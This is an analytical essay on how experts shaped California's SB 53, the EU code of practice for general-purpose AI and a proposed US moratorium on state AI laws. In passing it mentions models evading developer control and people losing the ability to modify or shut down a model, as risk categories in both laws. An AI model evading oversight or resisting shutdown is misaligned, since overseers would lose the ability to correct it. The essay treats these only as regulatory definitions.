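| Transparency | Disclose more about training data, safety, security, testing before release and how people use models | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Whistleblower protection | Consider covering dangers that break no existing law, and weigh the costs of including contractors | Covers reports of catastrophic risk, but only by employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
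| Incident reporting | Combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, under a narrow definition at first | Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may report too |
| Third-party assessment | Verify companies' claims independently and protect outside researchers from legal threats | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors; the law requires no audit and gives researchers no protection |
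| Thresholds | Do not use compute alone, avoid generic measures of company size, and make the metrics replaceable | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties; a state department recommends updates each year |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, published in September and also titled *SB 53* (2025), states, "This bill seeks to implement the report's recommendations." The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the working group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Another finding names the report and states that it and hearing testimony "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk".

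Several other findings copy the report's principles almost word for word. The group had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but the law's version of that sentence leaves out third-party evaluations. A finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks also became weaker, changing from "growing evidence" in July to "there is concern" in the enacted text.

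Legislators had little evidence on marginal risk. Committee staff quoted the group's advice to focus on it, but their passage on biological weapons relied on a classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Staff mentioned no comparison group that used only a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

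SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
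- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition treats the two main kinds of misuse, biological weapons and cyberattacks, differently. It covers a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people. It does not cover a model helping to write malicious software that does $3 billion of damage if people chose the target and directed every step. The July version of the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so the later amendments removed attacks in which a model only assists, which may be the more common form of computer misuse. July's wording also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final law, twenty separate attacks that each did $100 million of damage would not count, despite the $2 billion total.

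Another clause excludes risks from information that the public could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a stricter version of the marginal-risk test in SB 1047. A developer would struggle to use it to excuse a model that turned scattered facts into a workable plan, since the public sources would not contain the plan. The clause also stops developers from using one unsafe open model to justify the next, a problem NTIA had recognised. The group's advice on marginal risk supports this clause but probably did not lead to it, because the July bill had no such exclusion and committee staff listed it in September among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

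The incident rules are narrow too. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, whereas the July bill would have required a report even if nobody was hurt. Bommasani and colleagues gave this narrowing some support by recommending a tight definition to start with. But they also praised other industries' systems for recording near misses, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is a good example of one.

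Most of the law's burden falls on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it need not publish a safety framework or its risk assessments. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold.

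People used the report selectively when they argued over the revenue test. In July, committee staff cited the group's criticism of compute thresholds as a reason to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had recently proposed. But the group had also called generic tests of company size "generally undesirable", because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that passage against the bill, even though applying it would have put more duties on start-ups.

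### The missing audits

The version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly privacy committee in July did not require audits. Committee staff called auditing a key part of the report that the bill had not addressed, and persuaded Wiener to add an audit requirement. From 2030, independent auditors would have checked every year whether large developers were following their own safety protocols. Staff quoted the report at length and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged commenters' worry that there were too few qualified AI auditors, and chose the 2030 start date to give the auditing market time to grow.

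Wiener's September amendments deleted the requirement. The committee's September analysis lists the deletion first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify who requested it. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked Wiener for the recent amendments but continued to oppose the bill unless he changed it further, citing trade secrets, penalties and deadlines.

Supporters presented disclosure as a sufficient achievement. Anthropic endorsed the bill and told the committee that its disclosure requirements put the group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The law does provide some verification by punishing materially false statements and protecting employees who expose them. But the group had written of the tobacco case that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary. A developer can apparently comply with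 SB 53 without hiring an outside assessor, as long as it discloses that it hired none. Anthropic, which the law regulates, also had an interest in calling disclosure sufficient.

The deleted audits differed somewhat from what the group had recommended. Bommasani and colleagues distinguished contractors hired by a developer from third parties with no commercial ties to it, and an auditor paid by the developer would fall somewhere between the two. Their most specific proposal was a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, who risk losing their accounts or being sued when they test a company's model without permission. SB 53 does not include one. The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and committee staff pointed out that this would leave outside testers and auditors unprotected. The law thus relies heavily on a developer's own staff to find and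 report problems. California legislators returned to outside verification in separate bills in 2026.

### In force since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The main change was therefore that large developers could now be fined for breaking theirs. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

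Nobody outside government can yet judge the incident reporting system. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the thresholds are also due by then. CalCompute depends on the legislature funding it.

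The law has had a clearer effect on other states. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, though New York kept its shorter deadline. Legislators in Illinois have used SB 53 as a model too.

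Some of the borrowing went from other states to California. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues could already cite bills in New York and Illinois that combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits. A month later, California's committee staff pointed to the RAISE Act as a reason to put audits into SB 53. Similar clauses in the three states are therefore weak evidence that the California panel was their source.

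### A bill the governor could sign

The panel does better on the four questions about influence than Schumer's forums or Carnegie's debate. It reported before Wiener added the main duties, and lawmakers acknowledged it repeatedly. On one small point, SB 53 also uses the panel's research directly, with an unusually specific match in the text. The panel advised policymakers to consider when a threshold can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 tells the Department of Technology to consider the same three things, in the same order, when it recommends changes.

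On the fourth question, other explanations account for much of the report's apparent influence. SB 1047 already included published protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the 10^26 threshold. The report recommended none of the casualty, damage or revenue figures in SB 53. Its more distinctive contributions were probably the criteria for revising thresholds, the combination of mandatory and voluntary incident reports, and closer attention to models that companies use internally before release. Wiener also had a strong reason to write a milder bill whatever the experts said, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

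Official documents can also exaggerate the panel's role. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the Senate's final vote in September, includes a statement from Wiener's office that the bill let the attorney general adjust its scope "as recommended by the Report", but the amendments of 5 September had already removed that power. Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill with Encode and Economic Security California Action, made the same outdated claim in a letter it wrote with a coalition of advocacy groups. Senators who relied on this analysis would have thought the bill followed the experts more closely than it did.

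Little evidence suggests that the panel changed anyone's mind about whether to regulate. The Senate had voted unanimously for the early, milder bill before the panel published its final report. Newsom had already written in his veto message that California should adopt safety protocols without waiting for a catastrophe. Li's role doesn't prove that she changed her mind either, because her published objections to SB 1047 were about shutdown controls and open models, and SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

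The panel was more useful as political cover. Newsom had demanded a law based on evidence, and he could now sign one that cited experts he had chosen. Wiener could present his bill as the governor's own policy, which made a second veto harder to justify. This was mostly symbolic use in Weiss's sense, but it had practical value because without some such agreement California might have had no frontier law. The experts' authority was still limited. Committee staff used the report to get audits into the bill in July, but the audits were removed within two months after opponents objected.

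## Expert drafting of the European code for general-purpose AI

While Newsom's panel was advising California, 13 experts in Europe were drafting rules for the same kind of model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, called for a "code of practice" for general-purpose models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the independent experts to write it. They had more power than the Californians because legislators could not amend their text, although the Commission and the member states had to approve it.

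### What the AI Act left open

The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, because the model is widely used or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher, so the provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have these duties in Europe but none under SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk.

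The Act requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it does not explain how. It is a product safety law, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and such laws rely on standards bodies to write the operational rules. The code was meant to fill the gap until those standards existed.

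The code is voluntary, but it gives companies that sign and follow it an officially accepted way to show that they comply with their mandatory duties under the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have to prove compliance by some other method. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

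### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the matter. They ran four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Several had taken part in the American debates. Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed California's draft report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, one of that report's lead writers, was a vice-chair for transparency, and Markus Anderljung, who had written about tort law with Ketan Ramakrishnan, was a vice-chair for governance.

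Nearly 1,000 stakeholders joined the working groups, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The final code was more than two months late but came out three weeks before the Act's duties took effect.

The consultation was large and hurried. The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting started, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The chairs then had about a month at most to read the responses and write the next version. They warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that if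 a passage had not changed, they might not have got to it yet. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, thought the second draft handled systemic risk much better than the first. But Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, criticised the second draft's ambiguous language and the procedural hurdles that kept a wider range of people from taking part.

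### Which risks every signatory must assess

The most important list in the code is of the systemic risks that every signatory must assess, whatever it thinks of its own model. The table shows that list in each of the four versions.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Help with weapons attacks | Adds accidents and greater impact | Listed; any increase in impact must be significant |
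| Cyber offence | Listed | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Adds operational use | Listed; adds significant help to attackers |
| Manipulation | Listed | Large-scale, such as election interference | Distorting people's decisions | Distorting behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful people |
| Loss of control | Listed, with automated AI research as a separate risk | Renamed "loss of human oversight"; absorbs automated research | Original name restored | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |
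| Discrimination | Listed | Only if large-scale and illegal | Moved to an optional list | An example to consider |

*European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the November list, which had automated AI research as a separate item. It made sense to merge this item into loss of control later, because the chairs worried that AI research might speed up until developers could no longer predict or control the results.

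Small wording changes altered what companies have to test for. In December, the passage on biological and other weapons gave only one example, "significantly lowering the barriers of entry for malicious actors", which mostly describes help for novices. In March the chairs added models that increase the impact an attacker could achieve. This covers help for people who already have laboratory skills, a group for whom later trials found more cause for concern. The passage on cyberattacks is broader than SB 53's because it also covers models that help human attackers find weaknesses in software or carry out an attack.

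The word "significantly" introduces a form of marginal risk into both passages, though the chairs did not specify the baseline for comparison. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final code that covers systemic risk, lists human uplift studies as an example of a suitable evaluation, but a company may choose other methods.

The definition of manipulation changed the most between drafts. The December version was about democracy and public debate. The March version covered only cases where a model caused people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. A campaign that convinced a million people of a lie about an election, without changing how any of them voted, would probably not have counted. The final text covers beliefs as well as behaviour and mentions harm to democratic processes, so it restores much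 of what the March draft removed.

### Why discrimination became optional

Discrimination was the only one of these risks to be removed from the mandatory list altogether. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious but better handled under other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

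Suppose a company's new model ranks job applicants and marks down women. If discrimination were on the mandatory list, the company would have to evaluate the model for it and decide whether the risk was acceptable before release. Under the final code, the company must consider discrimination when it lists possible risks, but it may then conclude that the risk is not systemic because older, weaker models mark down women too. It cannot use that argument to skip biological weapons, which are among the four mandatory risks. For each of those four, it must also define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached.

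The chairs' first reason fits the Act, which limits systemic risk to dangers specific to advanced capabilities. Their second is weaker, because manipulation stayed on the list even though other rules cover it too. The March draft even defined manipulation partly by reference to practices that the AI Act already bans. Critics of the change can also point out that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and that a bias in one popular model can spread to thousands of products built on it. A company that may decide for itself whether a risk counts also has an incentive to exclude it.

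The final code is somewhat stricter on this point than the March draft. In March, risks to fundamental rights were "for potential consideration", but the July text commits signatories to draw on them when they compile their lists of risks. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch civil society organisation ALLAI, describes a process that begins with a broad range of risks, including harm to democratic processes, and gives particular attention to the four risks.

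### Separate workshops for the companies

Model providers could take part in the same surveys and working groups as everyone else, but the chairs also held workshops for them alone. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The companies had good reason to want that access, since they could influence the drafters more in a private conversation than through one of 354 submissions.

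The chairs' drafts contain a partial answer. The chairs stressed that they were independent, had also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament, and wanted the process to be as open as possible. The workshops also have a practical justification, because only the developers know how they test a model and how long the tests take. The objection still stands, because it is about unequal access rather than the chairs' honesty.

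Several changes between the second and third drafts would have pleased the companies. The chairs dropped all the numerical performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. They had planned to make signatories publish versions of their safety frameworks and model reports, but the third draft required this only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 19 in December to 16 in March and 10 in July, partly because the chairs merged some of them.

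Other changes went against the companies' interests. In March the chairs required companies to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months, three times as long as before. The final text requires outside experts to evaluate a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. This promise is close to the legal safe harbour that California's experts recommended and SB 53 left out. The companies clearly did not dictate the code, but it is hard to determine how much the workshops achieved, because the chairs' notes on each change refer to "stakeholders" without naming them.

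### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic. According to the page, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. No Chinese developer is on the list, so DeepSeek has not promised to follow the code.

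Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path with AI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to The Decoder. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, since Meta refused, though refusing means more work and more legal uncertainty for a company.

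Companies that sign also keep their access to the regulator. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Critics who thought companies had too much access during the drafting could make the same complaint about the taskforce's role in interpreting the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the rules' first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For older models, the rules become enforceable a year later (SCL, the technology lawyers' society, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a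 3% fine is €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. These are warnings and questions,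 and it is too early to know whether the Commission would pull a leading model from the market over a risk assessment it found inadequate.

### How much the experts decided

Influence is easier to trace here than in the American cases because the experts' final text became the code. After they finished, the Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted the code as an adequate way to comply. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four risks among those that providers must address. It also lists threats to fundamental rights, which suggests that officials do not regard the mandatory list as complete. This is direct use of expertise in Carol Weiss's sense, and it happened because the law provided for it.

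It is harder to tell how much of the list was the experts' own idea. Recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory passage that the final code cites, already mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. It even referred to lowering "barriers to entry". Freshfields thought the first draft's risks went beyond those in the Act and seemed to draw on a G7 code of conduct. In December, the chairs named the G7 code among their reference points, along with the interim version of the international scientific report that Bengio led.

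The companies' existing practices also influenced the code. In December, one of the chairs' criteria was whether developers or researchers had already shown that they could assess a risk, which favours the dangers AI companies had chosen to study. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code with five companies' safety frameworks, including versions that Anthropic and OpenAI published before the code was final.

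The experts therefore contributed most clearly by choosing among risks that others had already named. Recital 110 also mentions discrimination, which the chairs first made mandatory and later made optional. The list of risks stayed in the code, although the AI Office noted in the second draft that it might fit better in official guidelines. The chairs could then have lost control of the list, and it would have applied to companies that had not signed the code.

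The chairs had less success with advice on matters outside their text. On the day the code was published, the safety chapter's chairs warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the new enforcement team the Commission announced in July has 38 members. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office needs staff who can judge the quality of companies' risk assessments, which can run to hundreds of pages.

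## R Street's proposal to suspend state AI laws

In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, proposed that Congress suspend new AI regulation, including state regulation, for a "learning period". Within a year, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

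### A pause for lawmakers

Thierer published his proposal on R Street's website on 29 May 2024, when more than 700 AI bills were pending in Congress and the states. He called for a pause on AI regulation instead of the pause on AI development that some critics of AI wanted. Under his proposal, Congress would rule out any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also override state and local rules that interfered with a national market, with exceptions in areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement. He did not say how long the pause should last. Thierer (2024) attached the post to testimony he gave six days later to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, chaired by Martin Heinrich, one of the hosts of Schumer's AI forums.

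Thierer complained that legislators were reacting to "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots". Waiting would show which predictions came true, and existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and national security would apply in the meantime. This argument is reasonable for harms that courts and legislators can correct afterwards. If hiring software is biased, applicants can sue and the state can pass a law the next year. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because a disaster might itself be the first clear evidence of the risk.

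On biological weapons, the evidence at the time mostly supported Thierer's position, since the RAND and OpenAI trials had found no clear benefit from using a model. But NTIA, which also advised against new restrictions that summer, wanted officials to collect evidence in the meantime. Thierer asked federal agencies to review their existing rules, but he did not propose testing models.

His precedents came mainly from the early internet. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. He also cited a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of private human spaceflight, which expires in 2028. These laws show that Congress can hold back rules on a new industry, but such pauses tend to last. They are also imperfect analogies for AI, because a state can raise forgone tax revenue later,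 but no later law can undo a biological attack. The spaceflight law also offers little support for overriding the states, since it restrained only federal regulators.

### Into the budget bill

In early 2025 a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for comments on data privacy, including how state AI laws affected American leadership in AI. Thierer (2025) replied on 3 April in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He wrote that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on a national framework. He offered a moratorium on state AI laws as "a way out of this predicament". At a minimum, it would block state bills like SB 1047 that regulate the power or capabilities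 of frontier models.

Thierer quoted the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, who had warned against regulating "like Europe or California regulates". R Street was therefore offering a method to people who already shared its aim, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts.

The committee released a ten-year moratorium on 11 May and approved it three days later. Thierer testified to one of its subcommittees on 21 May, so his testimony could not have prompted the moratorium. The House passed the whole bill, H.R. 1, the next day by 215 votes to 214. The bill was President Trump's tax and spending package, and most of the debate was about those subjects.

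Putting the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill was tactical. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Senate's Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that have little to do with federal money. House Republicans had attached the moratorium to $500 million for AI in the Commerce Department's computer systems, but the moratorium's effect on the budget was still doubtful.

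### Broader than the proposal

According to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said he had written none of the bill's language. The differences between his post and the clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), support his claim.

| Subject | Thierer's post, May 2024 | House clause, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
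| Governments restrained | Federal, state and local | State and local only |
| Laws affected | Mainly new ones | New and existing ones |
| Length | Not stated | Ten years |
| What it would stop | New AI regulators, licensing, open-ended liability and state rules that disrupt a national market | Any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems |
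| Exceptions | Some state authority over education, insurance and law enforcement | Certain laws that help people deploy AI, and provisions with criminal penalties |
| Transparency rules | A milder alternative to regulation | Mostly blocked if they single out AI |

House Republicans added the exception for criminal penalties shortly before the vote. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the change followed consultation with consumer protection groups and would protect laws against child sexual abuse material. The exception would also have let a state keep a rule for frontier models if breaking it was a crime, but not if the only penalty was a civil fine. California legislators had removed criminal penalties for perjury from SB 1047 to make the bill milder, and the same change would have made a similar law easier to override under this clause.

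Supporters said that general laws, such as bans on deceptive advertising, would still apply to AI companies. But the clause joined the conditions for its main exception with "and", so read literally, it exempted only laws that met all of them. These included treating AI like comparable technology and having the "primary purpose and effect" of helping people adopt AI. A ban on deceptive advertising meets the first of these conditions but not the second. A court would probably have let states enforce such a ban anyway, because it does not regulate AI as such, but companies would have had grounds to sue.

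### The case for one set of rules

Supporters argued that AI companies sell across state lines and cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing on 8 May that having to do so would be "quite bad". Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders". The US Chamber of Commerce agreed. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, also endorsed the moratorium. He had signed his state's broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 with misgivings.

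The number of bills exaggerates the problem, since most never pass. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, Carnegie, 2025) reports that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images, and 17 dealt with political advertising. Only Colorado had imposed extensive duties on developers.

Thierer's concern for small firms is better founded, at least for laws like Colorado's. If ten states passed different rules for hiring software and each state's rules cost a company $100,000 a year to follow, the company would pay $1 million a year. That is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million, but only 0.001% of the revenue of a company that earns $100 billion. The concern applies less to laws on frontier models, whose thresholds exempt most start-ups.

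The argument about China depends on how much state laws would slow American companies. In his May testimony, Thierer put the digital economy's output at more than $4 trillion in 2022 but did not estimate what state AI laws would cost it. A law that made developers publish their safety tests would presumably slow them much less than one that required them to get a licence.

Other think tanks sided with R Street, with reservations. The Cato Institute called AI an inherently federal issue but thought the details of any preemption would matter. An article published by the American Enterprise Institute argued that state laws gave Congress an excuse to avoid hard decisions, and that suspending them would pressure it to act. The history of car regulation suggests the opposite. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers called for national emissions standards only after New York and Pennsylvania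 started considering their own. If Congress had suspended state AI laws for ten years, AI companies would have had less reason to accept a federal law.

### The case against a vacuum

Opponents mainly objected that Congress would remove state rules without passing any of its own. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told a Senate hearing in May that until Congress passed a preemptive law, "we can't call for a moratorium". Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argued in Lawfare that states were the only ones "currently positioned to lead".

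Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress had preempted state rules before without replacing them. They cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state rules that kept companies from offering telecommunications services. But the Federal Communications Commission kept regulating that industry, as Thierer had complained in 2024, and frontier models had no comparable federal regulator.

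State officials of both parties defended their authority. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the clause, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). So did 260 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) also lists 40 state attorneys general and the Electronic Privacy Information Center among the opponents.

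The opponents' most concrete case concerned child safety. At the House hearing on 21 May, members discussed a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself after using a Character.AI chatbot. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that a moratorium would let similar products spread. Supporters of the moratorium pointed out that the boy's family could still sue under existing law, and a judge had allowed their case to proceed. But Kak was arguing for preventing such harm, and a lawsuit comes after it has happened.

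### Where catastrophic misuse came in

Gounardes and Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, objected the day after the clause appeared. Their *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (2025) warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum" and of a gamble with Americans' safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about misuse in a *New York Times* essay on 5 June, mentioning a model that was close to being able to help with cyberattacks. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, and wanted Congress to write transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports. Anthropic already published safety reports, so such rules would have been easier for it to meet than for some competitors.

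Supporters Frazier and Thierer (2025) replied in *1,000 AI Bills* that state rules on frontier models were one of the two most troublesome kinds of AI law, and that many state AI bills rested on hypothetical concerns. They argued that the subject needed national policy because California could dictate how companies elsewhere developed their models. They also worried that developers would have to hire different auditors in different states. They accepted that Congress could still set minimum transparency standards for some frontier systems.

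The argument for national policy is the best of these. A biological attack would cross state lines, and the federal government has most of the relevant experts. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development and national security risks. But the House clause contained no federal safety rule, and the promise that Congress might write one later was worth little because it had failed to do so in 2023 and 2024.

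Existing law was a poor answer to catastrophic misuse. Laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products mostly punish harm after it has happened, and no company could pay the damages from an attack that killed thousands of people. The clause would also have blocked some of the learning that Thierer's "learning period" was supposed to allow. State laws requiring developers to report tests and accidents would have helped show whether the danger was hypothetical. A week after the Senate vote, Scott Wiener added such reporting requirements to SB 53. The moratorium would have made them unenforceable until 2035.

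### From a compromise to 99 votes

In June, Cruz rewrote the clause to satisfy the Byrd rule. Under his version, states could receive money from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they paused AI regulation, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If all 50 states had shared the fund equally, each would have given up only $10 million by keeping its laws. But the money was part of a popular federal programme for internet access, and Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to putting those grants at risk.

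Blackburn then agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, but she abandoned the deal shortly before the vote. She said Congress first had to pass a children's online safety law and a privacy law. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed the amendment to delete the clause, and the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins supported it. Only the Republican Thom Tillis voted against it.

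The moratorium was more popular than the vote suggests, and its opponents had not necessarily persuaded all 99 senators who voted to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record against child safety and their own governors. MeriTalk reported that Cruz himself voted to remove it.

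Concern about catastrophic misuse probably had little effect on the vote. When Cantwell explained it, she mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. None of the 17 governors came from a state that Thierer had listed as considering rules for frontier models. Those rules survived largely because the same clause also threatened laws protecting children and country musicians.

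### Preemption in the past

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress preempted state laws on earlier technologies, including cars and genetically modified food. They found that Congress usually set a federal rule, acted with support from both parties and left the states some authority. It tended to act after state laws had begun to conflict but before they were well established. The House clause included no replacement federal rule, passed without broad bipartisan support and covered nearly all state AI laws, few of which conflicted yet.

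Food labelling is an example of a successful bargain over preemption. In the late 1980s, manufacturers who feared differing state rules asked Congress to preempt them. State leaders worried that federal rules would be weak, and the first Bush administration was sceptical. The administration accepted preemption after legislators wrote tough federal rules and let states enforce them. A similar bargain on AI might have given Blackburn the child safety law she wanted.

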